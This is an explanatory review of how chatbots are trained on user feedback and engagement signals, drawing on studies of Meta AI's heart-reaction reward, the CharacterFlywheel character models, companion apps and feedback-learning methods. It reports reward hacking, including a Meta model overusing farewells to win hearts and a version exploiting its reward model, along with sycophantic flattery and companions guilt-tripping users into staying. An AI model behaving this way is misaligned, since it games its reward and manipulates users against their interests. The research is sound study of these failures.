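In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI said it had "changed how we use feedback" and was improving how it measured ChatGPT's long-term usefulness, not only whether people liked an answer at the time. It didn't describe the change or say how much weight ratings now carry.

OpenAI also says it cares less about time spent in the app than about whether people achieve what they came to do. A short visit may mean the answer worked. OpenAI still tracks whether people return each day, week or month, which it treats as a sign of usefulness.

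Waiting longer before measuring satisfaction would catch some errors, such as a flight the model never booked, but it may not catch flattery. In another study, Ibrahim and colleagues had people discuss personal matters with a chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version kept rating their conversations as more helpful than those with the neutral version did, and felt increasingly understood. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70), which a survey about the chatbot alone would not have measured.

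Return visits have a similar weakness, since Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to a chatbot that took their side. Return visits might still discourage extreme flattery if the weak effect Conlon and Schwardmann found is real. To detect ordinary flattery, OpenAI would also need measures that don't depend on whether users are pleased, such as whether the model keeps to a correct answer when someone objects.

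## Meta trains on reactions and continued use (2024–2026)

OpenAI has never published the weight it gave to users' ratings in GPT-4o. Meta has published such figures for one of its models, along with results from live tests. Two teams at Meta trained models partly on users' behaviour in its chat services. One team used a reaction directly as a reward, while the other tried several signals and kept them in a minor role.

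### Choosing the heart

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on Meta AI, the company's general assistant, where users can press and hold an answer to react with an emoji. The team wanted a signal that was plentiful, clearly positive or negative, and linked to long-term satisfaction. It measured satisfaction by retention, meaning whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

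The team compared three signals from users' first day, adjusting for how many requests each person made and how many images they asked for. When the share of answers with a heart was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user stayed were 8% higher. The odds were 5% higher for the same difference in thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down, so the team chose the heart.

An 8% rise in the odds is modest. If half of new users stay, it would raise that share to about 52%. The figures also compare different people, so they don't show that a model will keep more users if it gets more hearts. Someone who already likes the assistant may both send hearts and come back.

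### Predicting a rare reaction

The team trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. Only about 0.1% of Meta AI's messages get one, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples, to give the model enough of them to learn from. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest request, the answer, and a label for heart or no heart.

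A missing heart is weak evidence about an answer, since 999 in 1,000 answers get none. Still, given one answer with a heart and one without, the classifier scored the one with the heart higher 85% of the time, and length had little influence on its scores. But it was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely send a heart when the model refuses a request. Filtering the training data barely reduced this bias, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to correct it.

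Han and colleagues also tested whether labels on single answers can replace pairs. They took a public set of labellers' comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and marked it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred answer than one trained on the full pairs. But the labels came from paid comparisons, so they were much cleaner than hearts.

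The classifier also helped forecast how a new model would affect the number of hearts. The team had ten candidate models answer the same 10,000 prompts and compared each model's average score with the change in hearts when it went live. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta could reject a model before release if it was likely to earn fewer hearts. Han and colleagues recommend using the score only alongside checks on helpfulness, facts and safety. They add that retention is much harder to predict because it depends so little on any one answer.

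None of those ten models had been trained directly on hearts, so the correlation couldn't show whether the scores would remain reliable under the over-optimisation that such training can cause.

### Three weights for the same reward

To find out, the team trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. For each prompt, the model wrote four answers and learned from the one with the highest score. A reward model trained on labellers' comparisons scored helpfulness, another scored safety, and the classifier scored how likely an answer was to get a heart. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) were the same in every version, and only the weight on hearts changed.

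| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts per million answers, live | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

In a live A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, hearts rose by 9.7% for the moderate version and 28% for the aggressive one. Hearts are rare, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, roughly 1% to 19% and 19% to 37%. The calculation treats every prompt as independent, but one person can send many, so the true intervals are probably wider and the smaller gain might be due to chance.

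The classifier's scores had risen by 18% and 33%, within those margins. It still predicted hearts reasonably well after the model had trained against it, but other measures of quality had declined.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the aggressive version. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward model's score is arbitrary. The scores fell by 0.07 and 0.25 points. If they follow the pairwise formula, labellers would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time.

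The trained models sounded more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but their answers were about as long as before. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The models had less opportunity to gain from a warm tone when answering factual questions.

The aggressive version also began to overuse sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!", even when the user hadn't finished. When one person typed gibberish several times in a row, the model answered each message with another farewell. Users often send a heart to close a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

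The goodbyes were the most visible form of reward hacking, but if "bye" still doubled the chance of a heart, the extra goodbyes would account for only about 2 points of the 28% increase. The general change in tone presumably accounts for much more. It is harder to classify as reward hacking, since some users may really have preferred it.

The team considered the moderate version a healthy balance and saw no repetitive farewells, although the model's use of "bye" had nearly tripled. For later models, the team suggested counting the heart score only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. Retention was the reason for choosing hearts, but the team didn't publish the effect on it, and a model that keeps ending conversations could earn more hearts while losing users.

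### Fifteen versions of a social chatbot

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta project whose stated goal was engagement. The project produced models for AI characters that people create and share on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team built fifteen versions from early 2024 to spring 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024.

It measured two kinds of engagement over a week:

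breadth = average share of days on which a user was active

depth = total activity ÷ number of users who were active at all

Activity can be, for instance, the number of messages sent. Depth leaves out people who never used the product, so it can rise without anyone chatting more. Suppose 50 active users send 1,000 messages, for a depth of 20. If ten users who sent two messages each stay away, the other 40 still send 980, and depth rises to 24.5. Breadth would fall, which is a good reason to measure both.

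Neither quantity gives a training algorithm a score for a single reply. The team therefore used a cycle that turned conversations into comparisons and comparisons into a reward:

1. **Sample traffic.** Software removed unsafe or identifying material from users' conversations and thinned out near-duplicates. No character could supply more than 3% of the sample, and at least 10% had to be first turns.
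2. **Collect labels.** Labellers read the character's description and the conversation, then chose the more engaging of two replies. They also flagged needless refusals and stock phrases, and rewrote poor replies. Some judged saved conversations, while others chatted with the characters themselves.
3. **Train the reward model.** A 70-billion-parameter model learned to predict the labellers' choices with the pairwise formula.
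4. **Train the chatbot.** A Llama 3.1 model imitated selected good replies, learned from some comparisons through DPO, and then went through reinforcement learning against the reward model.
5. **Test with users.** The team usually gave 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one for seven days.

Each cycle needed fresh data. A reward model predicted only about 56% to 62% of labellers' choices in the next batch of saved conversations. After the team added that batch to the training data, accuracy on it rose to 72–74%. On live chats with labellers, reward models did little better than chance on the next batch. In another test, training the same chatbot on prompts from the latest version's traffic gave 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than training it on prompts from older versions' traffic.

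The eight public versions had these results:

| Version | Reward model's win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
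| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

The win rate is how often the reward model rated the new version's reply better than the old version's. Internal traffic consists of conversations that staff and contractors held with the characters.

Nie and colleagues count seven of the eight versions as improvements, although version 8's changes could be due to chance. The largest gains, 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth, came from different versions. Not all of the improvement came from feedback. Version 9 introduced image generation, and version 10 let characters send pictures without being asked, which the team considers the main reason for version 10's gain.

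The characters also became better at following their creators' instructions. An AI judge found breaches in 26.6% of replies from version 2 and 5.8% from version 8. The labellers had been correcting such breaches while they judged engagement. But version 7 scored 50.5% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for Meta's Llama 3 model of the same size.

### Why version 12 failed

In November 2024, version 12 looked like the best yet on user traffic, where the reward model scored it higher than the older version 70.7% of the time. On internal traffic, it scored higher only 43.7% of the time. With real users, breadth hardly changed and depth fell by 2.9%.

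The team concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the chatbot towards replies that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. The chatbot had improved on the user prompts that shaped the reward, but not in other conversations. The team now treats a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. It also set a ceiling of 65% for the win rate, with 60% as the ideal, because a version that beats its predecessor by too much may be exploiting a flaw in the reward.

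The evidence for the 65% ceiling is weak, because a single failure can't establish where the danger begins. In Nie and colleagues' results, version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user traffic and the largest gain in breadth, although they write that versions 13 to 15 stayed below the ceiling. Version 11 had also passed 65% and done well. Version 12 stands out more clearly for the 27-point gap between its two win rates, compared with 11 points for version 14.

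### Four biases in what users do

The team also trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, send a heart, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write a comment. It found four reasons not to use these predictions directly as a reward.

Users often give ratings late in a conversation. For example, a user asks a character to plan a birthday party. The character asks how many guests are coming, gets an answer and produces a plan. The user gives the plan a thumbs-up but doesn't rate the question, even though the plan depended on it. A reward model trained on these ratings gives higher scores to long, finished answers than to useful questions.

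People also tend to press thumbs-up as they leave, when the messages are full of thanks and good wishes. The reward model can then learn to reward the pleasantries rather than what satisfied people. Meta AI learned to say "bye" from heart reactions in the same way, and Nie and colleagues see a link between this and the flattery that OpenAI found in GPT-4o.

The share of positive ratings differs greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. If 90% of ratings are positive in one use and 60% in another, a classifier can predict many ratings by recognising the use, without judging the reply. A chatbot trained against that classifier might learn to steer ordinary conversations towards the use with better ratings.

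Finally, a user's mood carries over from earlier turns, so someone who has enjoyed the conversation may reward a dull reply, and someone the character has already annoyed may reject a good one. The reward models gave too much weight to signs of earlier satisfaction and too little to the latest reply.

Correcting the reward doesn't always correct the chatbot, because the chatbot also copies the style of the conversation so far. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input, but the chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. The team now also cleans up the conversations it uses to train the chatbot.

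### Why labellers' comparisons remained the main reward

When a labeller compares two replies to the same message, the user's purpose and earlier mood are the same for both. The provider can also choose which pairs to show labellers. Meta's team left out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model couldn't rely on those features. Meta doesn't have this control over what users react to.

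Labellers' judgments of engagement were noisy. When three labellers judged the same pairs, a reward model's accuracy on labels drawn at random from the three hardly improved with training, staying at about 59–60%. On pairs where all three agreed, accuracy rose from 67% to about 71%. The team could measure this noise by asking several people the same question, which it couldn't do with a user who reacts only once.

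The team kept only two user signals, predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up and whether they would continue the conversation. It used them to help choose training examples through rejection sampling, in which a model writes several replies to a message, scoring models rank them, and the best reply becomes an example to imitate if its score is high enough. The ranking relies mainly on the labellers' reward model, supplemented by the predicted user signals.

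This limits the damage a biased signal can do, because the signal can only favour one of the replies already written. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot can keep moving towards whatever the signal rewards. But repeated selection isn't safe in itself. Han and colleagues also trained their model on the best of four answers, and over thousands of steps it still learned to say goodbye. The low weight on user signals probably matters as much as the method.

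The two predictions mostly agreed with the labellers' reward model, and their scores rose from version 7 to version 12, so they would have been a poor warning of version 12's failure. Nie and colleagues leave open how to use such signals well in reinforcement learning.

### Engagement and welfare

Using labellers made the reward less noisy but didn't change its purpose, because they were choosing the more engaging reply. Breadth and depth measure how much people use a chatbot, not whether it benefits them.

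Companion apps provide clear examples of the difference. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 1,200 farewell messages to characters on six popular apps. In 37% of the replies, the character used guilt, curiosity or another emotional tactic to keep the user there, such as "Please don't leave." In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such replies increased activity after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Anger and curiosity, rather than enjoyment, explained the increase. A test of depth would count all this activity as a success. The study doesn't show that training on engagement produced the tactics, since companies or character creators may have written them into the characters' instructions.

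Long conversations can also accompany serious harm. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) covers 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, mostly GPT-4o. After a message expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. When the chatbot implied that it was sentient, the rest was over 50% longer. The study selected people who reported harm, so these figures don't describe ordinary users. Romantic messages may also result from long conversations rather than cause them.

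Randomised trials give less reason for alarm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared people who chatted with a companion every day for three weeks with people who played word games. It found no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial of this design in which the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) concludes that heavy use alone can't explain how people fare.

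Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in an interview quoted by FlowingData (2025) that AI friends would probably not replace in-person contact, and that many people have less connection than they want. If he is right, more use could mean that the product is meeting a need.

### Do retention and safety checks constrain the goal?

A company can reply that it also cares whether people come back. Users may stay for a few more messages out of guilt, but they have little reason to return to a product that annoys them. OpenAI treats return visits as a sign of usefulness, and Meta chose the heart reaction because it was linked to retention. The farewell experiments partly support this argument, because the manipulative replies also made people more inclined to quit the app. Checking weeks later whether users have returned might therefore penalise tactics that are rewarded when messages are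 counted immediately.

But people can keep using a product that isn't helping them. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who had used it most intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, mainly because heavier users spent less time with other people in person.

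The links were weak, and 63% of the original participants didn't return. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether chatbots took time away from friends or people with less company used chatbots more. Even so, a company that measured only retention would have counted the heaviest users as its most successful cases.

Safety checks are the other constraint. Nie and colleagues describe automatic checks on new characters, live conversations and training data. The system rejects a character that fails any required rule and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. A new model must pass automated tests and withstand testers' attempts to provoke unsafe behaviour. These checks can stop a character from sending a dangerous message, but a user can become dependent through messages that are each harmless on their own. None of the release metrics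 the team lists measures loneliness, dependence or well-being.

The checks may also miss what they are meant to catch. In 2025, 404 Media reported that a *Wall Street Journal* investigation had found Meta's companions engaging in sexual speech with minors. 404 Media's report doesn't establish which model or version was responsible. Meta accused the journalists of forcing "fringe" scenarios. Minors have since lost access to AI Studio, the service for which Nie's team built its models.

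In Han's experiment, a separate safety reward didn't fully protect safety either. Unsafe answers rose from 11.4% to nearly 13% in both versions trained on hearts, although the weight on safety stayed the same.

### What a seven-day test can't show

Meta's A/B tests provide good evidence that a new version changed how much people chatted during one week. Multiplying the eight breadth results gives a total gain of about 21% if every gain lasted after its test ended, but some of the new versions' appeal may have been novelty.

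*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer experiment. It assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of a Llama model, ranging from cold and formal to strongly relationship-seeking. Participants talked to it for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, they rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. A seven-day test would have covered only about the first five sessions.

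As the weeks went by, participants found the chatbot less appealing but felt sadder about ending the conversations, especially with the relationship-seeking versions. Those versions also increased participants' wish for AI companionship in future. About 23% of all participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. The relationship-seeking versions had no measurable benefit for emotional or social health, and participants found them no more helpful than the distant ones.

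Participants followed a fixed schedule, so the experiment can't show who would have kept using the chatbot by choice. Moderately friendly versions did best on both appeal and attachment, which suggests that optimising for engagement would stop increasing warmth at some point, possibly at the level that creates the strongest attachment.

Averages over a week can also hide a small group whose use has changed greatly. Suppose 1,000 people send 20 messages each. If ten of them start sending 400 and the rest don't change, depth rises by 19%, almost as much as in Meta's best result. The same figure could come from everyone sending about four more messages, which would raise far less concern. Nie and colleagues didn't publish the distribution.

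Meta could learn about lasting effects by keeping a small random group of users on an older version for several months, then surveying them and users on newer versions about their lives outside the app. But the team releases a new version every three to six weeks, so the results would come too late for most release decisions, which would still have to be based on a week of data.

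## Learning from what users write and do (2025–2026)

Users of Meta AI send a heart for about one answer in 1,000, and the heart doesn't show what they liked. Many more users write another message, and they often say in it what was wrong. For example, if someone asks for a chart and then asks for a label on its y-axis, the provider can see what was missing. If its terms allow training on conversations, the provider can collect these messages at no extra cost, as well as actions such as copying an answer or keeping an edit.

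Jaques and colleagues had already recommended learning from the text of people's replies in 2020. By 2025, language models could do the reading, which made it practical to search a million conversations for complaints. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o sort the messages that users wrote in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million ChatGPT conversations:

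| Kind of message | Share |
|---|---|
| First request in a conversation | 27.1% |
| New request | 40.4% |
| Another attempt, with feedback on the last answer | 26.5% |
| The same request repeated, without feedback | 4.8% |
| Praise | 1.3% |

Retries with feedback outnumber praise by about 21 to one. After the fifth turn of a conversation, they make up 83% of messages, perhaps because satisfied users have already left. Ratings, by contrast, can be mostly positive. Chai's users gave four stars out of four 84% of the time.

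### Does the content of a complaint help?

Users sometimes praise bad answers and complain about good ones, so the simplest way to use a follow-up message, treating it as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, can mislead. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that many of the praised answers on one website came from conversations where the user was encouraging the model to break its safety rules. *WildReward* (2026) reports complaints about answers in which the model had rightly refused a request. Software also misses a lot of feedback. In 109 conversations that Liu and colleagues labelled by hand, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

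They then tested whether the content of complaints helps in training a model. They took 20,000 conversations containing complaints from WildChat and another 20,000 from LMSYS, a collection from the website Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each original request, one after seeing the first answer and the complaint, and one after seeing only the request. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate one set of answers or the other. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions, and on WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users.

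| Source of complaints and model | MT-Bench, complaint ignored | MT-Bench, complaint used | WildBench, complaint ignored | WildBench, complaint used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved the MT-Bench score in three of the four settings but lowered the WildBench score in all four. One likely reason is that the model sees only the original request during training, while the answer it imitates meets a wish that the user expressed later. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the model learns to give vegan recipes to people who never asked for them. Liu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that this does more harm on WildBench because its requests are already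 well specified, so a model that guesses at unspoken wishes follows the requests less closely.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* offers another explanation, that AI judges overlook the improvements. The researchers took 500 good answers and made four faulty versions of each, for example by swapping cause and effect, then asked models to revise the faulty versions with and without feedback. They also used 1,000 complaints from real conversations. Feedback raised the share of real complaints resolved from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. Yet when only the revision made with feedback resolved the real complaint, an AI judge preferred it just 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one.

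This is good evidence that feedback helps a model repair the answer that prompted it, at least when the errors were planted. For those errors, people's checks largely matched the AI's verdicts on whether a revision had worked, but the match was weak for real complaints. The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't show that the next user gets a better answer. Biased judging may have hidden some benefit in Liu's tests, but GPT-4 graded both benchmarks and found gains on one.

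### Rewrites and personas

Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, found a way to limit the vegan-recipe problem. A language model summarised each user's past conversations in a short "persona", which might record a preference for answers with statistics. The trainers put this persona in the prompt, so the model being trained could learn to give vegan recipes to people whose personas mention a vegan diet.

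They used the personas in two training methods. In the first, the model rewrote an unsatisfactory answer using the follow-up message, and the trainers recorded the rewrite as better than the original. DPO, which learns directly from pairs, could then use the two answers. In the second, for requests with no feedback, the model wrote 64 answers, a reward model given the persona scored them, and the best and worst became a pair.

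The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model, in both ways. OpenAI's o3 then read each user's earlier conversations and judged whether that user would prefer the new model's answer or ChatGPT's original one. The table also gives results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test that has no information about users:

| Training | Preferred to ChatGPT's original answer | AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for length |
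|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5% | 20.9% |
| Rewrites that ignored the follow-up | 46.3% | 34.7% |
| Rewrites guided by the follow-up | 52.0% | 35.2% |
| Reward model without personas | 47.9% | 77.0% |
| Reward model with personas | 51.3% | 77.9% |

Rewriting answers raised the first score by nearly 20 points, but rewrites that ignored the follow-up still raised it by about 14. On AlpacaEval, the follow-ups added only half a point. Much of their value therefore seems to come from adapting answers to particular people. Giving the model the persona when it answered, as well as in training, raised the score for guided rewrites from 52.0% to 54.9%. Ten people preferred answers from the trained Llama models over those from the untrained ones 73% to 74% of the time, but they were judging replies to other people's requests.

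The method also depended on an existing reward model to filter the data for quality. Guided rewrites raised the user-based score by 23.4 points with this filtering and by 2.5 points without it. Training on a few conversations from each of 1,268 users worked better than training on the same amount of data from ten users.

The answers in WildChat came from ChatGPT. The team didn't want to train on them, so it kept the users' messages and had Llama write new answers to fit around them. A complaint in the training data could therefore refer to a fault that was in ChatGPT's answer but not in Llama's. A provider training on its own conversations wouldn't have this problem.

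Jin and colleagues also report that feedback from simulated users raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The researchers took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in which people had already marked the faulty steps, and generated comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The comments identified real errors without giving the right answer. An actual student might complain about a correct step, so the result shows only what a model can learn from accurate criticism.

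### Feedback on individual words

A follow-up can also show which words were wrong. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for YES or NO, gets "YES, water is wet" and objects that they wanted only one word. The method runs the same model over its original answer twice, with and without the objection in the prompt, and compares the probabilities of each token:

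signal = log[ π(token | request, follow-up) / π(token | request) ]

Both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens in the answer. Suppose the comma after "YES" has a probability of 0.50 without the objection in the model's context and 0.05 with it. The signal is log 0.1, or about −2.3, so training makes the comma less likely. The probability of "YES" hardly changes, so training barely affects it. A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct word.

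This works only if the model interprets the follow-up correctly. If the user objects to a true statement and the model would accept the objection, the same calculation trains the model to avoid that statement.

### Correcting for users who stay silent

Most people who like an answer neither comment on it nor copy it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe a copy as the product of two conditions, each equal to 1 if it is met and 0 if it isn't:

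copy = likes the answer × acts on it

A user who doesn't copy an answer may have disliked it, or may have liked it but had no reason to copy it. The share of satisfied users who copy an answer also depends on the task. People often copy useful facts into a document, but seldom copy part of a friendly chat.

Suppose 60% of users like the answers in both settings. Of those who like an answer, 50% copy it in the factual setting and 5% in the chat:

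| Out of 100 answers | Factual questions | Friendly chat |
|---|---|---|
| Liked and copied | 30 | 3 |
| Liked but not copied | 30 | 57 |
| Not liked | 40 | 40 |

Users copy 30% of the factual answers and 3% of the others, so a reward model that treats every uncopied answer as a failure would predict that factual answers are ten times as likely to please. A chatbot trained on its scores might give lists of facts to people who wanted a conversation. Meta's team found a similar bias in ratings, which its classifiers predicted by recognising the kind of conversation.

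Dividing by the action rate removes the difference:

factual questions: 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60

friendly chat: 0.03 / 0.05 = 0.60

The log records which answers users copied, but not which ones they liked. A copy rate of 3% could mean that 60% of users liked the answers and 5% of those copied them, or that 30% liked them and 10% of those did. If the provider believes that 10% of satisfied users copy an answer when only 5% do, its estimate of how many users were satisfied will be half the true number. The provider could measure this rate by asking a random sample of users whether they liked an answer and checking how many of the satisfied ones had copied it.

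Low action rates also make the corrected figure less precise. With 1,000 answers in each setting, its margin of error is about 6 percentage points for factual questions but 21 for the chat. If nobody copies answers in some setting, the correction can't be calculated. The correction also assumes that copying means approval, so it would count a programmer who copies faulty code into a bug report as a satisfied user.

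Wang and colleagues use a more elaborate method than division. They train one model to estimate the chance that a user likes an answer and another to estimate the chance that the user acts. Together, the two estimates give the probability that a user liked an answer they didn't copy. In the example, this is 43% (30/70) for factual questions and 59% (57/97) for the chat. The reward model then treats an uncopied chat reply as 59% liked and 41% disliked, instead of as a failure.

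The researchers proved that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated probabilities are right. In their tests, the method explained 31%, 52% and 79% of the variation in preferences on three data sets. Treating every uncopied answer as disliked explained 12%, 15% and 55%. A baseline that weighted examples by the estimated action rate did hardly better, at 6%, 15% and 59%, because it still treated uncopied answers as disliked. On one data set, the method's advantage was largest when only 10% of satisfied users acted and nearly disappeared when 90% did.

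The researchers simulated copies instead of observing real ones. They started from data sets with explicit ratings and hid most of the positive ratings according to action rates they had chosen. This let them check the estimates against the original ratings, but it also guaranteed that every simulated copy meant approval, which is not guaranteed in commercial logs.

### Choosing which feedback to learn from

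Even when a provider reads a complaint correctly, it may not want to change the model for everyone. A classifier used in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* classified only 48% of real complaints as containing a lesson for all users who might ask the same question. The vegan request was one of the exceptions.

In August 2026, Li, Pan and colleagues proposed splitting each message into parts before deciding what to do with them (*Different Feedback, Different Updates*). The language model labels a part "Fix" if every good answer to the original request would have to satisfy it, "Spec" if it is an optional refinement, and "Null" if it gives no reliable direction. Suppose a user asks for a short explanation and gets a long one with a factual error. In the next message, the user corrects the error, asks for fewer words, suggests a comparison with a kitchen and requests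 an unrelated poem. The correction and the request for fewer words are Fixes, the suggested comparison is a Spec, and the poem request is Null.

One small add-on to the same model learns from Fixes and changes the model's usual answers. Another learns from Specs what kind of refinement to suggest. Given the request and the finished answer, it either suggests a refinement or leaves the answer alone. The Null parts are not used for training.

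With Ministral 3, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on 15,000 pieces of real feedback, the system raised the share of prompts on which the model followed instructions exactly by nearly 4 percentage points, to 69.7%. Its AlpacaEval 2.0 score rose by 2.5 points, and its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. When the researchers trained the usual answers on Specs as well as Fixes, the instruction score was 2 points lower. When they gave the second add-on no examples of when to leave an answer alone, the instruction score fell by 12 points, to 57.6%, so much of the system's skill lies in recognizing when a preference doesn't apply.

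Li and colleagues also compared the real feedback with feedback from simulated users. An AI annotator rated the first feedback on a task fully usable in 97.0% of simulated cases but only 50.4% of real ones. The difference remained large after adjusting for the kind of task. Results from simulated users, such as those from Jin's reasoning test, may therefore overstate how much a provider can learn from its logs.

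Over many rounds, a few wrong lessons can do lasting damage. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, November 2026) studies small models that work by day and train each night on the attempts a judge has accepted. In most of the 127 runs, a model with 0.6 billion parameters shopped for simulated customers and was scored out of 100 on how well its purchases matched their requests.

When attempts were judged by their true outcome, the score rose from 13 to 62 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, the score reached about 55 after a week but had fallen to 27 by day 14. Kongsilp then built a separate judge that read customers' reactions. An early version wrongly counted messages such as "thank you so much for trying" as approval. Scores in three of the five runs with that version fell to between 0 and 3 after one night, because the model had learned from failed attempts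 and stopped buying anything.

A later version first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, and didn't learn from the message if they hadn't. It mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8% in the previous version. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, while the fifth collapsed after a single bad lesson. By day 60, the four successful runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They were learning from only about two attempts a day, and Kongsilp doesn't know whether this caused the decline.

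A clear verdict didn't help when the customer couldn't see the result. In a customer-service test, simulated customers sincerely thanked the model for bookings and refunds it had got wrong, because the outcome was in a database they never saw. The judge read their thanks correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on those conversations completed 4% of its test tasks after 30 days, down from 23%. Training on the true outcome also lowered the overall completion rate, to 13%, because most successful examples came from airline tasks and the model got worse at the others. The travel company would have the same problem if it treated travellers' thanks as evidence that a flight had been booked.

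These results come from very small models and simulated customers. In the shop, a model learned to complete a purchase and little else, and a few bad examples could undo that learning. A larger model learning a subtler skill might be less fragile, but a customer's thanks still wouldn't reveal a mistake that the customer couldn't see.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programmers can check more of what a model does for them, since they can read the code, run it and delete it. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, used their reactions to train its own coding model, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described a cycle that took about five hours:

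1. **Collect.** Cursor gathers billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of the model.
2. **Score.** Software converts what users did and wrote into rewards.
3. **Train.** Reinforcement learning adjusts all the model's weights.
4. **Test.** The new version takes a set of automated tests, including Cursor's own coding benchmark.
5. **Release.** If the tests show no serious decline, users get the new version and the cycle begins again.

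The speed keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. For example, users' reactions on Monday might show that the model asks too few questions, and an update makes it ask more. A second update using Monday's data would push the model further in the same direction, even though the number of questions may now be right, which fresh data would show. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data increases the risk of over-optimisation, and that even with on-policy data the reward is noisy enough to need large batches.

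Cursor published three results from an A/B test of Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

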